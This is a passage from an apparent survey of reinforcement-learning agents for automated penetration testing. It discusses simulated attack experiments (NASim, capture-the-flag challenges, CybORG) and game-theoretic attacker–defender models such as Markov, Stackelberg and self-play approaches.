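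Schwartz compared three agents that used tabular Q-learning with ε-greedy, tabular Q-learning with UCB, and deep Q-learning. Each trained for two minutes on a laptop. All three found nearly the best attack on three networks of 16 machines with different layouts. An attack had to exploit at least three machines, so the highest possible total was 20 − 3 = 17 points, and each agent's best run scored between 15 and 17. The deep agent reached both sensitive machines in every test run. On the simplest layout, the tabular ε-greedy agent reached both in 90% of runs, while an agent that chose actions at random did so in 97%.

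The random agent's success is less surprising given that it had 500 actions and never lost progress. If only one of the 96 actions makes progress at each stage, random choice finds it after 96 attempts on average, so three stages take an average of 288. On the other two layouts, the random agent still succeeded in 40% and 53% of runs. The trained agents stood out for using fewer actions, since the random agent's best scores ranged from −49 to −177. A success rate in this kind of simulator means little unless the number of actions is also reported.

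Schwartz then varied the size of the network from 3 to 43 machines. All three agents performed well with up to 18. Beyond that, the performance of the deep agent and the UCB agent declined quickly, while the tabular ε-greedy agent continued to perform well up to 33 machines (elsewhere the thesis says 38) but did worse than random at 43. On networks of 18 machines with up to 51 exploits, the tabular ε-greedy agent stayed near its best performance, and the deep agent did little better than random.

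This is weak evidence that tables scale better than neural networks. Both had two minutes to train, and on one of the 16-machine networks the tabular agent completed about 241,000 practice attacks in that time, while the deep agent completed only about 4,000. On another, the deep agent found a good policy after about 100 attacks, while the tabular agents needed more than 1,000. Schwartz expected deep agents to handle larger networks with more training time, but thought that time alone would not solve the problem of the growing list of exploits.

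### Capturing the flag

A capture-the-flag challenge is an exercise for human hackers, who must exploit a deliberate weakness in a system, or a chain of them, to retrieve a hidden token called the flag. These challenges suit machine learning because the goal is unambiguous and social engineering, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, is normally off limits.

*The Agent Web Model* (Erdődi and Zennaro, 2020) first describes such a challenge as a game between two players, an attacker and a web server. But a static server makes no choices, since it responds to each request by fixed rules, which may include chance. The paper therefore moves the server's behaviour into the transition function, leaving the attacker as the only player.

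Zennaro and Erdődi (2020), in *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, trained tabular Q-learning agents on simplified capture-the-flag challenges to find out how far an agent could get by trial and error alone. The agent lost 1 point for each attempt and gained 100 for capturing the flag.

In the easiest challenge, a server has 64 ports and the flag is behind one of them, chosen again each episode. The agent can scan the server, which reveals the vulnerable port, or try the exploit on any port. The best policy is to scan once and then exploit the port that the scan reveals. The agent needed about 200 episodes to learn this, because its 65 actions are identified only by number and it has to learn from experience what the scan does.

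The scan helps because one action reveals something about all the others. Zennaro and Erdődi contrast this with a "max-entropy" system, in which the attacker learns from each attempt only whether it worked. The attacker can then only try every possibility, and there is no strategy to learn. Zennaro and Erdődi argue that penetration testing differs from board games and video games, which have stable rules that a player can discover, because a well-defended system reveals as little as possible.

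In harder challenges, they gave the agents some prior knowledge in one of three forms:

- **Lazy loading** creates an entry in the table only when the agent first meets a situation, on the assumption that most situations never arise. In a challenge with roughly 2.6 million possible states, the table had about 350,000 entries after a million episodes.
- **State aggregation** treats situations as the same if the programmer knows that they call for the same behaviour. An agent searching a small website learned one policy for all files instead of one for each. It needed only about 180 states and captured the flag in eight to ten actions, about the minimum.
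- **Imitation learning** starts the agent off with examples of successful attacks. After 100 demonstrations and 100 practice episodes, an agent did as well as one that had practised alone for almost 2,000 episodes. With 500 demonstrations, it matched 100,000 episodes of unaided practice.

Zennaro and Erdődi conclude that an agent can in principle learn without any model, but that harder problems may need prior knowledge in practice. They value reinforcement learning because designers can choose how much to tell the agent and how much to let it discover. This is a more modest case than Schwartz's, in which the agent does without expert models of exploits. Experts still contribute, but they supply hints or examples instead of a full account of how the system behaves. Imitating those examples, however, makes an agent less likely to find attacks that differ much from what people already do.

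### Long lists of actions and rare rewards

The Agent Web Model describes websites at seven levels of detail, and the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. At the lowest level, a site is a set of linked pages, and the agent can read a page for links or search it for the flag. With ten pages, there are 20 actions, and about 500,000 states if the agent keeps track of which actions it has tried. A short hand-written program could solve this level by reading every page and then searching every page. Two levels up, a request can include one parameter with a name and a value. With five possible names and five values, a ten-page site has 780 actions and about $3 \times 10^{234}$ states. The highest level is meant to resemble real attacks on websites.

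For most of these levels, Erdődi and Zennaro use a reward of 1 for the flag and 0 for anything else. If all estimates start at zero, the bracket in the Q-learning update stays at zero, and the agent learns nothing, until it first finds the flag by accident. This takes longer when there are more actions to choose from. Subtracting a point per action, as Schwartz did, discourages wasted actions but doesn't guide the agent towards the target.

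Deep Q-learning also has a problem with long lists of actions. Tran, Akella and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deep hierarchical reinforcement agents for automated penetration testing* that the neural network has to estimate a value for every action at every step, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. If many actions have similar values, it isn't clear which to choose, and training becomes unstable.

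Their remedy is to split the choice among several agents. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, numbered 0 to 999. One agent picks the first digit, another the second and another the third. If they pick 4, 3 and 7, the program combines the digits as

$$(4 \times 10 + 3) \times 10 + 7 = 437$$

and carries out action 437. Each agent has ten options, so the three neural networks have 30 outputs between them instead of 1,000. The number of agents grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. All of them receive the same reward, and each runs its own deep Q-learning. In CybORG, a simulator for both attack and defence, the group found the best attack faster and more stably than a single deep Q-learning agent.

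The split gives each agent fewer options, but there are still 1,000 combinations to explore. Tran and colleagues concede that exploring enough of them may not be feasible when rewards are rare or the list of actions is extremely long. The digits may also be arbitrary, so that actions 430 to 439 are attacks on ten unrelated machines. An agent that picks a good first digit gets a poor reward if another agent picks a bad last one.

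*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Artificial Intelligence-enabled Autonomous Penetration Testing in Cyber Security* (Tran, 2022) deals with both weaknesses. In the "cascaded" version, an extra neural network combines the agents' estimates and trains them together. Tran tested it on a maze with 4,096 actions and on simulated networks of 50 to 100 machines, and again reports faster and more stable learning than with one deep Q-learning agent. Another version splits each action by its meaning, so one agent chooses the type of attack and a second chooses details such as the target machine. A filter then removes combinations that make no sense. Schwartz had suggested something similar, in which one agent chooses the machine and another chooses the exploit, as in the POMDP method of Sarraute and colleagues.

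Tran handles rare rewards by adding a higher-level agent that sets intermediate goals. A lower-level agent earns a reward for reaching each one, so it can start learning long before it reaches the target. The program finds candidates for useful intermediate goals itself, by grouping states that tend to lead to similar futures.

### Learning one network by heart

An agent that masters one simulated network may have learned how to attack networks or may only have memorised that one. In *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024), researchers tested this in an extended version of NASim with deterministic exploits, which work if they match the target and fail otherwise. In early trials, agents trained on a single network skipped the scans and repeated a memorised attack. The researchers therefore switched among all 24 possible orderings of four machines, which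 would be like changing the machines' addresses on a real network.

Deep Q-learning could learn one ordering, but none of 384 differently tuned agents could learn two at once. Tabular Q-learning learned all 24 orderings of one scenario but failed on the other two scenarios. Only A3C, a method in which many copies of an agent practise in parallel and pool what they learn, learned all 72 orderings of the three scenarios. It fell short after 8 million training steps but succeeded after 200 million. The deep Q-learning agents trained for at most a million steps, so the comparison is not quite even.

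A3C could also solve some orderings it had not trained on, but the evidence that it generalises is weak. In the first scenario, it needed to train on 20 of the 24 orderings to solve the other four. In the second, it needed only 12, but two of the four machines were empty, so the 24 orderings were really 12 distinct ones, each counted twice, and some of the "unseen" networks may have been identical to ones from training.

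Simon and colleagues went further in 2025 and generated a new network for every episode. In StochNASim, their version of NASim, each network has five to eight machines, and the operating system, services and processes on each machine change every time. The agent has to gain full control of two sensitive machines worth 100 points each. It loses 1 point for each scan and 3 for each exploit or privilege escalation. Exploits and privilege escalations work 90% of the time if they match the target.

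The agent also sees much less than in Schwartz's experiments. It receives only the result of its latest action, so if it scans one machine and then another, it loses the first result unless it has some form of memory. A service that a scan has ruled out looks the same as one the agent has never scanned for.

Simon and colleagues compared five ways of handling this. All use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps instead of deriving it from estimated action values. The plain version has no memory. The other four use a window of recent observations, a running record of everything found so far, or a neural network with built-in memory (an LSTM or a Transformer-XL). They tuned each version over 250 trials, then used its best settings in five new training runs of 5 million steps each.

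| Memory | Training steps until progress levelled off | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | Mixes all types of action and needs many more steps |
| Recent observations | 4 million | Scans little and tries exploits in turn |
| Running record | 1 million | Scans, then picks the matching exploit |
| LSTM | 4 million | Scans, but takes almost twice as many steps as the best agents |
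| Transformer-XL | 2 million | Never scans and tries everything in turn |

The agent with the running record learned fastest and earned the highest final reward, even though the record is the simplest kind of memory and just keeps every positive finding. But the record gives the agent prior knowledge, as Zennaro and Erdődi did in their experiments. It relies on the fact that nothing on the network changes during an attack, so a finding stays true once the agent has made it. The agents with an LSTM or a Transformer-XL had to learn what was worth remembering.

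The agents with a running record, a window of recent observations or a Transformer-XL all finished in 15 to 20 steps on average, although one of them never scanned. The small number of exploits helps to explain why skipping scans made so little difference. With two operating systems and two services, there are four possible exploits per machine, of which one fits. Trying them in turn takes 2.5 attempts on average, which loses 7.5 points if we ignore the 10% failure rate. Using two scans and then the right exploit loses 5 points. Scanning saves only 2.5 points per machine, which is little next to a reward of 100. With the roughly 700 exploits in Core Security's collection, trying each in turn would take far too many attempts, so the agents' results would probably differ more on a more realistic network.

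In a separate experiment, Simon and colleagues measured the effect of memorisation. They trained the agent with the running record on four fixed networks, one of each size. It scored an average of 195 points on those networks but failed badly on 100 new ones. When the same kind of agent trained on a new network in every episode, it scored 167 points both in training and on networks it had never seen.

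Agents can memorise features of their training networks even when those networks vary. Four of the five kinds of agent did best on networks of exactly seven machines. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the program that generates the networks, which always puts the seventh machine in the same place, so agents could learn to head for it. The agents had become good at attacking the networks this program produces, but this does not show whether their policies would work on real machines.

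### Detection and response

In all but one of the experiments above, nobody notices the attack. As in the POMDP of Sarraute and colleagues, the risk of detection at most lowers the reward for an action, and Simon and colleagues give it as one reason for penalising exploits more than scans. A failed exploit carries the same penalty the hundredth time as the first, and it alerts no one. The Transformer-XL agent tries everything in turn, which would probably get it caught on a monitored network. Its 15 to 20 steps would then no longer look nearly as good as those of an agent that scans first.

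The defender's responses are missing too. Simon and colleagues point out that hosts may shut down and firewall rules may change during an attack, which may make earlier findings wrong. This would affect the running record most, because it never removes anything. The record's success depends on earlier findings staying correct, so a defender could undermine it by deliberately changing the network.

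The exception is another of Zennaro and Erdődi's challenges, in which the server has 16 ports and detects each scan with probability $p$. When it detects a scan, it moves the vulnerable service to a random port, which makes the scan result out of date. A tester who alternates between scanning and trying to exploit the port that the scan revealed needs about $2/(1-p)$ actions on average, which is 2 if the server never detects a scan and 4 if it detects half of them. Trying the ports one by one without scanning takes 8.5 actions on average, so scanning is worthwhile only if the server detects fewer than about three in four scans.

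The trained agents behaved much as this calculation suggests. At $p = 0.1$ they scanned and then attacked, and at $p = 0.5$ they still relied on scans but succeeded less often. At $p = 1$, where every scan was detected, they could only guess. They then needed more than 16 actions on average because they still occasionally took random actions. Whenever one of these was a scan, the service moved, and their earlier failed guesses no longer helped them locate it.

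This server is still part of the environment, so Q-learning can treat its response as another random event. Moving the service carries no penalty, and $p$ stays the same whatever the tester does. A human defender has to decide how closely to watch the network and when a change is worth the disruption, and can revise both decisions after seeing what the tester does.

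## Attack and defence as a two-player game

The web server in the last experiment followed a fixed rule: if it detected a scan, it moved the vulnerable service. A defender who decides how to respond has to be a second player in the model. A two-player *stochastic game* consists of:

- a set of states $S$, which describe the network and how far the attack has progressed
- two sets of actions, $A_1$ for the attacker and $A_2$ for the defender
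- a transition function $T(s,a_1,a_2,s')$, which gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ if the attacker takes action $a_1$ and the defender takes action $a_2$
- two reward functions, $R_1(s,a_1,a_2)$ for the attacker and $R_2(s,a_1,a_2)$ for the defender
- a discount factor $\gamma$

Both players choose their actions at the same time. If the defender's policy never changes, finding the attacker's best response means solving an ordinary MDP. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the other's. Every discounted game with finitely many states and actions has at least one such equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, $R_2 = -R_1$ for every state and pair of actions.

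### Why both players choose at random

Suppose the attacker can attack machine A, worth 3 points, or machine B, worth 1. The defender can watch only one of them, and an attack on a watched machine earns nothing. The game is zero-sum and lasts one round. The attacker's points are:

| | Defender watches A | Defender watches B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 3 |
| Attack B | 1 | 0 |

An attacker who always chose A would earn nothing against a defender who expected it. An attacker who instead chooses A with probability $p$ earns an average of $1-p$ points if the defender watches A and $3p$ if the defender watches B. The attacker can guarantee only the smaller of these averages, which is largest when the two are equal. This happens at $p = 1/4$, where both are 0.75.

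The defender can reason the same way. If the defender watches A with probability $q$, an attack on A earns $3(1-q)$ points on average and an attack on B earns $q$. The larger of these is smallest at $q = 3/4$, where both are again 0.75:

$$\max_p \min\bigl(1-p,\;3p\bigr) = \min_q \max\bigl(3(1-q),\;q\bigr) = 0.75.$$

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the highest average payoff the attacker can guarantee equals the lowest average payoff to which the defender can limit the attacker. This payoff is called the *value* of the game.

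The attacker can go for the less valuable machine three times out of four because the defender is watching the other one just as often. The exact probabilities also matter, since a defender who tossed a fair coin would lose 1.5 points on average to an attacker who always chose A, twice the value of the game.

### Minimax over many steps

In a longer attack, each entry in the table also has to include the value of the state that comes next. With $R$ for the attacker's reward, the equations for a zero-sum stochastic game are

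$$Q(s,a_1,a_2) = \gamma \sum_{s'} V(s')\,T(s,a_1,a_2,s') + R(s,a_1,a_2),$$

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{a_2} \sum_{a_1} \pi(a_1)\,Q(s,a_1,a_2).$$

Here $\pi$ is the attacker's list of action probabilities in state $s$. These are the planning equations for an MDP, except that the defender picks the action that is worst for the attacker.

Suppose that taking machine B also gives the attacker a route to other machines, and that this route is worth 2 points after discounting. An unwatched attack on B is then worth 3 points instead of 1. Both players should now choose each machine half the time, and the value of the game doubles to 1.5. A defender who considered only immediate losses would watch B too little.

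To solve such a game, one can guess the value of every state, fill in the tables, solve each table with linear programming (a standard optimisation method) and repeat with the new values. Discounting ensures that the values converge.

*Markov Game Modeling of Moving Target Defense for Strategic Detection of Threats* (Chowdhary, Sengupta and colleagues, 2018) used these equations to place intrusion detectors in a cloud network. Moving target defence means changing a network or its monitoring so often that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. The defender can't run all the detectors because they use computing power and bandwidth that the cloud company could sell. If the selection were fixed, an attacker would eventually learn to avoid it.

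In their example, the attacker starts with limited access to a directory server and wants to control a file server, either directly or through a web server. Both players know all the vulnerabilities, which the defender cannot yet fix, and both can see the current state. In one state, the attacker can attack either the web server or the file server, for these rewards:

| | No monitoring | Monitor web server | Monitor file server |
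|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Attack web server | 7 | −5 | 10 |
| Attack file server | 10 | 10 | −7 |

The 7 and the 10 in the first column are the impacts of the two attacks on a public scale for rating vulnerabilities. Monitoring costs the defender 2 points for the web server and 3 for the file server. If the defender catches an attack on the web server, the attacker therefore loses 7 − 2 = 5 points. (By the same rule, the middle entry in the last row should be 12.)

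With a discount factor of 0.8, the defender's best strategy in this state is to monitor the web server 55% of the time and the file server 45%. When only the file server remains to attack, the defender always monitors it. At the start, the defender leaves the directory server unmonitored 40% of the time. Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that defenders can favour performance near the entry points but should put security first near the target.

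The minimax strategy gave the defender better results than the best fixed placement or a uniformly random one. But all the results are calculated from the game, and no strategy can beat minimax in the worst case, so only the size of the gap is informative. The same applies to a larger example, in which the group built a network from the machines of a student security competition and let the defender run two of five detectors. Choosing several detectors at once makes the calculation harder because the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

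An earlier paper by the group, *Adaptive MTD Security using Markov Game Modeling* (2018), avoided solving a linear program for each state by restricting the attacker to one fixed action per state and letting the defender see that action. This made the problem an ordinary MDP, but the defender no longer had any reason to randomise. On a network of three machines with 100 known vulnerabilities, countermeasures for half of the vulnerable states reduced the attacker's reward to about 30 points when the defender used the model to choose them, compared with about 65 when the defender started with the most severe vulnerabilities.

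### Lye and Wing's game

Lye and Wing modelled an attack as a general-sum stochastic game in *Game Strategies in Network Security* (2002), and a journal version followed in 2005. Their network has a public web server, a file server and a workstation. Each state records the software, user accounts and data on each machine and the traffic on each link, so there are about 4 billion possible states.

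Lye and Wing kept only 18 of these, picked by hand to cover three attacks: defacing the website, overloading the network from inside and stealing data. Each player has three actions in every state, and doing nothing is often one of them. Even this small game took about 45 minutes to solve on a 600 MHz computer.

They found the equilibrium with a non-linear program whose unknowns are both players' policies and each state's value to each player. The constraints require that no action in a state be worth more to a player than that state's value. The program minimises the gap between these values and the returns the policies produce. If the gap is zero, neither player can gain by deviating, so the policies form an equilibrium.

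The rewards are mostly minutes of the defender's repair time. For example, removing a compromised account and restarting the web service takes 10 minutes. The theft of important data has no natural repair time, so Lye and Wing gave the attacker 999 points for it. They chose the transition probabilities by intuition. Some of the resulting values are:

| State | Value to attacker | Value to defender |
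|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 210.2 | −206.8 |
| Password-stealing program on the web server | 716.3 | −715.1 |
| Same program, but the defender has a detector | 148.2 | −185.4 |
| Attacker controls the file server | 1065.5 | −1049.2 |

In a zero-sum game, the two values in each row would be exact opposites. Here they differ because the defender's loss from some actions is larger or smaller than the attacker's gain. The difference in normal operation is only 3.4 minutes, or less than 2%. The largest difference in any of the 18 states is 37 minutes, in the state with the detector. The game is therefore general-sum, but close to zero-sum.

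Lye and Wing also chose a general-sum game because, they say, it may have several equilibria, and the defender can learn more from each one about how the attacker might behave. They say that a zero-sum game always has a unique equilibrium, but only its value must be unique, and more than one strategy may achieve it. In the game with machines A and B, suppose the defender has two identical detectors for machine A. The defender should still watch A three quarters of the time, but can divide that time between the detectors in any way.

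Multiple optimal strategies cause no problem in a zero-sum game, because any optimal strategy for one player is a best response to any optimal strategy for the other. In a general-sum game, equilibria can have different values, and if each player follows a different one, the result may not be an equilibrium. A defender who finds three equilibria therefore has three forecasts and no obvious way to choose between them, although Lye and Wing found only one equilibrium.

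Lye and Wing also simplify the strategies when they interpret them. In the equilibrium, an attacker who has broken into the web server defaces the website with probability 0.33, installs the password-stealing program with probability 0.10 and does nothing with probability 0.57. Lye and Wing leave out doing nothing and rescale the other two probabilities to 77% and 23%. But the defender's strategy is a best response to an attacker who does nothing more than half the time, not to the rescaled strategy.

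### What the zero-sum assumption buys

The main advantage of a zero-sum model is that, if $R$ measures everything the defender loses, the minimax strategy guarantees an average loss no greater than the value of the game. This limit holds whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker has a different goal or makes mistakes.

The minimax guarantee holds even if the attacker is not rational. This partly answers an objection from Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues (2022). In *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors*, they say that real attackers do not typically behave like the rational attacker of the models, who always chooses the most rewarding action. They studied how attackers do behave by running capture-the-flag exercises with people of varying skill. The minimax strategy can be wasteful, though, because a defender who knew that most attackers overlooked machine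 B could safely watch it less. The guarantee also covers only the attacks in the model. Chowdhary and colleagues left unknown vulnerabilities for future work, and a strategy that is safe against every listed attack may do badly against an unlisted one.

Zero-sum games are also easier to solve. Each state has only one value, so methods that store values in tables and update them work. In a general-sum game, a state can have several equilibria with different values, and it isn't clear which value to use when updating earlier states.

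When defence loses the defender many points, the assumption has the strange effect of rewarding the attacker for doing nothing. In the table by Chowdhary and colleagues, the attacker earns 2 or 3 points for doing nothing while the defender loses points for monitoring. Solving that table without the later states gives an equilibrium in which the attacker does nothing 73% of the time and still averages 2.35 points. The defender monitors the web server 50% of the time, the file server 45% and neither 5%.

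Now suppose the monitoring costs affect only the defender's score. The attacker gains 7 or 10 points for an undetected attack, loses the same amount for a detected one and scores zero for not attacking. In equilibrium, the defender monitors each server half the time and never leaves both unmonitored, and the attacker averages zero points. The defender's strategy has barely changed, so the zero-sum version was a reasonable guide to defence, but it predicted the attacker's behaviour poorly because the attacker would now have no reason to attack this network if attacks took any effort.

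Chowdhary and colleagues planned to move to general-sum games because the players' rewards are often not exactly opposite. The same four researchers did so a year later in *General Sum Markov Games for Strategic Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Sengupta, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2019). They point out that an attacker does not care about the quality of service that the defender's customers receive, so they no longer counted the performance loss from each detector as a gain for the attacker. They estimated this loss by simulating the network. *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2020) also uses a general-sum stochastic game, to find ways of tracking suspicious data that use the defender's resources efficiently.

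Attackers with other aims are harder to include. One attacker may want to take the service offline, while another may want customer records and could lose access during the downtime. A zero-sum model treats both as if they wanted whatever hurts the defender most. A general-sum model can give them different rewards, but the modeller must know what each attacker wants and how much. Lye and Wing's rewards show how rough such estimates can be, since the 999 points for stolen data largely determine which states are most valuable.

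### When the defender commits first

In the games described so far, neither player knows what the other will do in the current round. In a *Stackelberg game*, the defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker observes it before responding. This model fits attackers who can study a network for weeks before acting.

In a zero-sum game, committing to the minimax probabilities neither helps nor hurts the defender. In the game with machines A and B, a defender who announces that it will watch A three quarters of the time still loses only 0.75 points on average, because the attacker doesn't know which machine the defender is watching on a given day. A defender who instead commits to always watching A, and lets the attacker find out, loses machine B every time, or 1 point.

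In a general-sum game, it can help a lot. Suppose the defender loses 1 point in each round it monitors. If an attack is unmonitored, the attacker gains 4 points and the defender loses 10. If an attack is monitored, it fails and the attacker loses 6 points. When the players choose at the same time, the only equilibrium has the defender monitoring 40% of the time and the attacker attacking 10% of the time, and the defender loses 1 point per round on average.

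But if the defender publicly commits to monitoring 41% of the time, the attacker loses an average of 0.1 points per attack (0.59 × 4 − 0.41 × 6). The attacker therefore stays away, and the defender loses only 0.41 points per round. Without the commitment, a defender who expected no attacks would stop monitoring, and the attacks would resume. A zero-sum model can't represent this kind of deterrence, because an attacker who stayed away would still gain the points the defender loses by monitoring.

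*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) makes the attacker's effort part of the model. The attacker picks a path through the network and an amount of effort $a$, for a payoff of

$$a\,\Theta - g(a),$$

where $\Theta$ measures how exposed the path is and $g(a)$ is the cost of the effort. The defender's total cost is the expected damage, which grows with $a\,\Theta$, plus the cost of the network design and its security controls. If $g(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}c\,a^2$ for some constant $c$, the attacker's best effort on the most exposed path is $\Theta/c$, and $a\,\Theta$ becomes $\Theta^2/c$. Halving the exposure of that path therefore cuts the damage by three quarters, provided no other path is now more exposed, because the attacker also puts in half the effort.

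Stackelberg games became popular through physical security. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk et al., 2011) cites two major applications, at Los Angeles airport and in the US Federal Air Marshals' programme. It also notes that, in practice, the defender may not know whether the attacker has been watching. If a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them, every Stackelberg strategy is also part of a Nash equilibrium, so the defender can use it whether or not the attacker has been watching. Korzhyk et al. found that this often fails when the attacker can attack several targets. This matters for computer networks, where most attacks go through several machines.

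On networks, the defender often commits to lasting changes. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) describes an "attack graph game" by Durkota and co-authors, in which the defender first adds decoy machines and the attacker then plans the best attack with that knowledge. Durkota's team solved the game for a business network of 20 machines in under 10 seconds.

In the model by Speicher and colleagues, the defender first makes fixes such as updates and firewall changes, and the attacker then attacks the repaired network. Some fixes cost less when the defender repeats them on other machines. The program looks for the fixes within a given budget that minimise the attacker's best chance of success. Limiting the defender's costs with a budget avoids the problem with the detectors, because the attacker gains nothing from the defender's spending and the players have opposing goals only over whether the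 attack succeeds.

Wong's *Strategic adversarial analysis of a game theory security model*, from late 2025, solves a Stackelberg game with reinforcement learning. Each machine in its network sends something of value to the defender along any open path. The defender protects machines within a budget. The attacker sees which ones are protected and then disables others, which blocks everything that flows through them. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's.

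Wong trained the two policies in turn, each against the latest version of the other, until their choices stopped changing. On a random network of 30 machines, the defender learned to protect the machines whose loss would cut off all the others, but the attacker could still disable a large part of the network. The method does not reliably reach an equilibrium, because the result depends on the training settings, and there may be more than one equilibrium. The attacker never has to break in step by step, so the model is closer to sabotage than to a penetration test.

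*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) models movement through a network. The defender places detectors and returns at random times, and the attacker advances between visits. If the attacker takes an average of two steps between visits, the chance of completing a route of $\ell$ steps before the next visit is $(2/3)^\ell$, or 44% for two steps and 13% for five.

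In their small example, an attacker can reach the target by either of two short routes, each with an 80% chance of success, or by a long route with a 35% chance. The defender can protect one of the four machines on these routes. At least one short route always stays open, so an attacker who knows which machine is protected succeeds 80% of the time. An attacker who only believes that each machine has a 25% chance of being protected expects to succeed 60% of the time.

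Kouam and Rass do not let the defender choose at random, because they think security staff need clear instructions. In this example, that restriction weakens the defence considerably. A defender who protected one short route half the time and the other the rest of the time would cut the attacker's chance of success to 40%, even if the attacker knew the probabilities.

On a published 16-node attack graph of a mobile industrial robot, the best defence protected the same nodes whatever the attacker knew, because most attacks had to pass through a few bottlenecks. With five protected nodes, the attacker's calculated chance of success was 2.5%, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded the shortest routes.

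### Is a penetration test a game?

Hoffmann doubted whether game-theoretic models apply to penetration testing. One argument is that the game is basically over once the defender notices the intrusion. Hoffmann also pointed out that people traditionally use penetration tests to strengthen defences, not as a back-and-forth with an attacker. Modelling the attacker's side well is already hard, and modelling future exchanges with a defender would require many more guesses. Hoffmann accepted that game theory is useful elsewhere in security, and did not claim to have settled the question for penetration tests.

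By contrast, Schwartz and colleagues see penetration testing as essentially a partially observable stochastic game. Finding good policies for such games is an open problem, so their own model represents the defender as a single number.

The two papers make different assumptions about what happens after the defender discovers an attack. In one test, Schwartz and colleagues used the data theft scenario from Lye and Wing's game but hid the state from the players. The defender can undo parts of the attack, but the attacker can try again. A run ends only when the attacker steals the data or after 100 steps. Under Hoffmann's assumption, many of these runs would end much earlier. Neither paper gives figures on how often real intruders carry on after a defender has noticed them.

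Lye and Wing's own game gives Hoffmann some support. They describe the defender's side as "simplistic and uninteresting", since the defender needs to act only when it suspects an attack. They single out one state in which the two players can play against each other in real time, when the defender notices unusual traffic and must decide whether to install a detector. In many other states, at least one player has no meaningful choice.

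Some security exercises are games. In the competition that Chowdhary and colleagues took their machines from, eight teams of defenders try to keep their services running while experienced hackers attack them. The defenders have to record and report the attacks, and the exercise continues after they discover one.

Hoffmann later co-wrote the paper by Speicher and colleagues, which includes a defender, but only for a single exchange. A single exchange fits the traditional purpose of a penetration test. The owner wants to know which weaknesses to fix, and the next attacker will face the repaired network. Testing whether the security staff can find an intruder and keep that intruder out requires a game with many moves, because the test then also measures the staff's responses.

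## Training attacker and defender against each other

A game with many moves soon becomes too large to solve exactly. Lye and Wing had to cut about 4 billion states to 18 before they could compute an equilibrium. Instead, two learning agents, an attacker and a defender, can play against each other in a simulator until both play well, a method called *self-play*. It produced some of the strongest board-game programs, such as AlphaGo, which played against copies of itself. In network security the two players have different actions, so each needs its own policy.

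### How self-play works

Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, use the following procedure for a zero-sum game in which the winner of each simulated attack earns 1 point and the loser loses 1:

1. Both players start with random policies.
2. They play a batch of games on the simulated network with their current policies.
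3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts both policies, so that actions that tended to lead to wins become more likely.
4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3 until their policies stop changing.

Here both players update after every batch. Some researchers instead freeze one player while the other learns, as Wong did in the Stackelberg game in the previous section. The learner can then use any of the methods for a lone tester.

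Against a fixed opponent, Q-learning converges because the same action in the same state always has the same chance of success. In self-play, that chance depends on the opponent's changing policy, so an estimate that was right earlier in training may now be wrong. Hammar and Stadler point out that self-play often converges in practice, but that nobody has proved it must.

Training the attacker and defender against each other can make them cycle through the same policies, as in the game with machines A and B from the previous section. An unwatched attack earns 3 points on A and 1 on B, and the defender can watch only one machine. Suppose the attacker always attacks A and the defender always watches B. The defender learns to watch A, so the attacker switches to B. The defender then learns to watch B, and the attacker returns to A. After these four updates, both players are where they started.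 Each update beats the opponent's current policy, but neither player learns to choose at random with the right probabilities.

McDonald (2023), in *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, calls this a strategic cycle and compares it to rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that has just learned to play scissors has forgotten how to beat rock. Smaller updates may not help, because the policies could circle the equilibrium instead of jumping around it.

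### Fictitious play

One remedy is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, both players work out a best response to the opponent's average past behaviour instead of only to its latest policy. The result of the training is the average of each player's responses, not the last one.

In the example, attacking A is better as long as the defender has watched A less than three quarters of the time, and watching A is better as long as the attacker has attacked A more than a quarter of the time. These thresholds are the equilibrium probabilities, so each player's response pushes the other's average towards its equilibrium value.

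Suppose the attacker starts by attacking A and the defender by watching B. After 16 rounds, the attacker has attacked A exactly a quarter of the time, but the defender has watched A 94% of the time, far too often. After 232 rounds, the attacker's share is again a quarter and the defender's has fallen to 81%. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the averages always converge on an equilibrium, though often slowly. The individual responses never stop switching between A and B, and only their average is a good strategy.

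On a larger network, nobody can calculate a best response exactly, so each player learns one by reinforcement learning. McDonald saves every trained policy and draws opponents from the collection during later training. Hammar and Stadler use a looser version of the same idea. They add both players' current policies to a pool every 50 updates and sample opponents from it, so that an agent is less likely to specialise in beating a single opponent. (Double oracle, which the next section covers, solves a small game between the saved policies to decide how often to use each.)

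### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A steady win rate does not show that two players have reached an equilibrium, because both may have overlooked the same attack. A better measure is *exploitability*, the amount that best responses could gain against the current policies. If $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is the attacker's average total reward when the attacker uses policy $\pi_1$ and the defender uses $\pi_2$, the exploitability of the pair in a zero-sum game is

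$$\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1',\pi_2) \;-\; \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1,\pi_2').$$

The first term is what the best possible attacker would earn against this defender, and the second is what this attacker would earn against the best possible defender. At an equilibrium both equal the value of the game, so the exploitability is zero.

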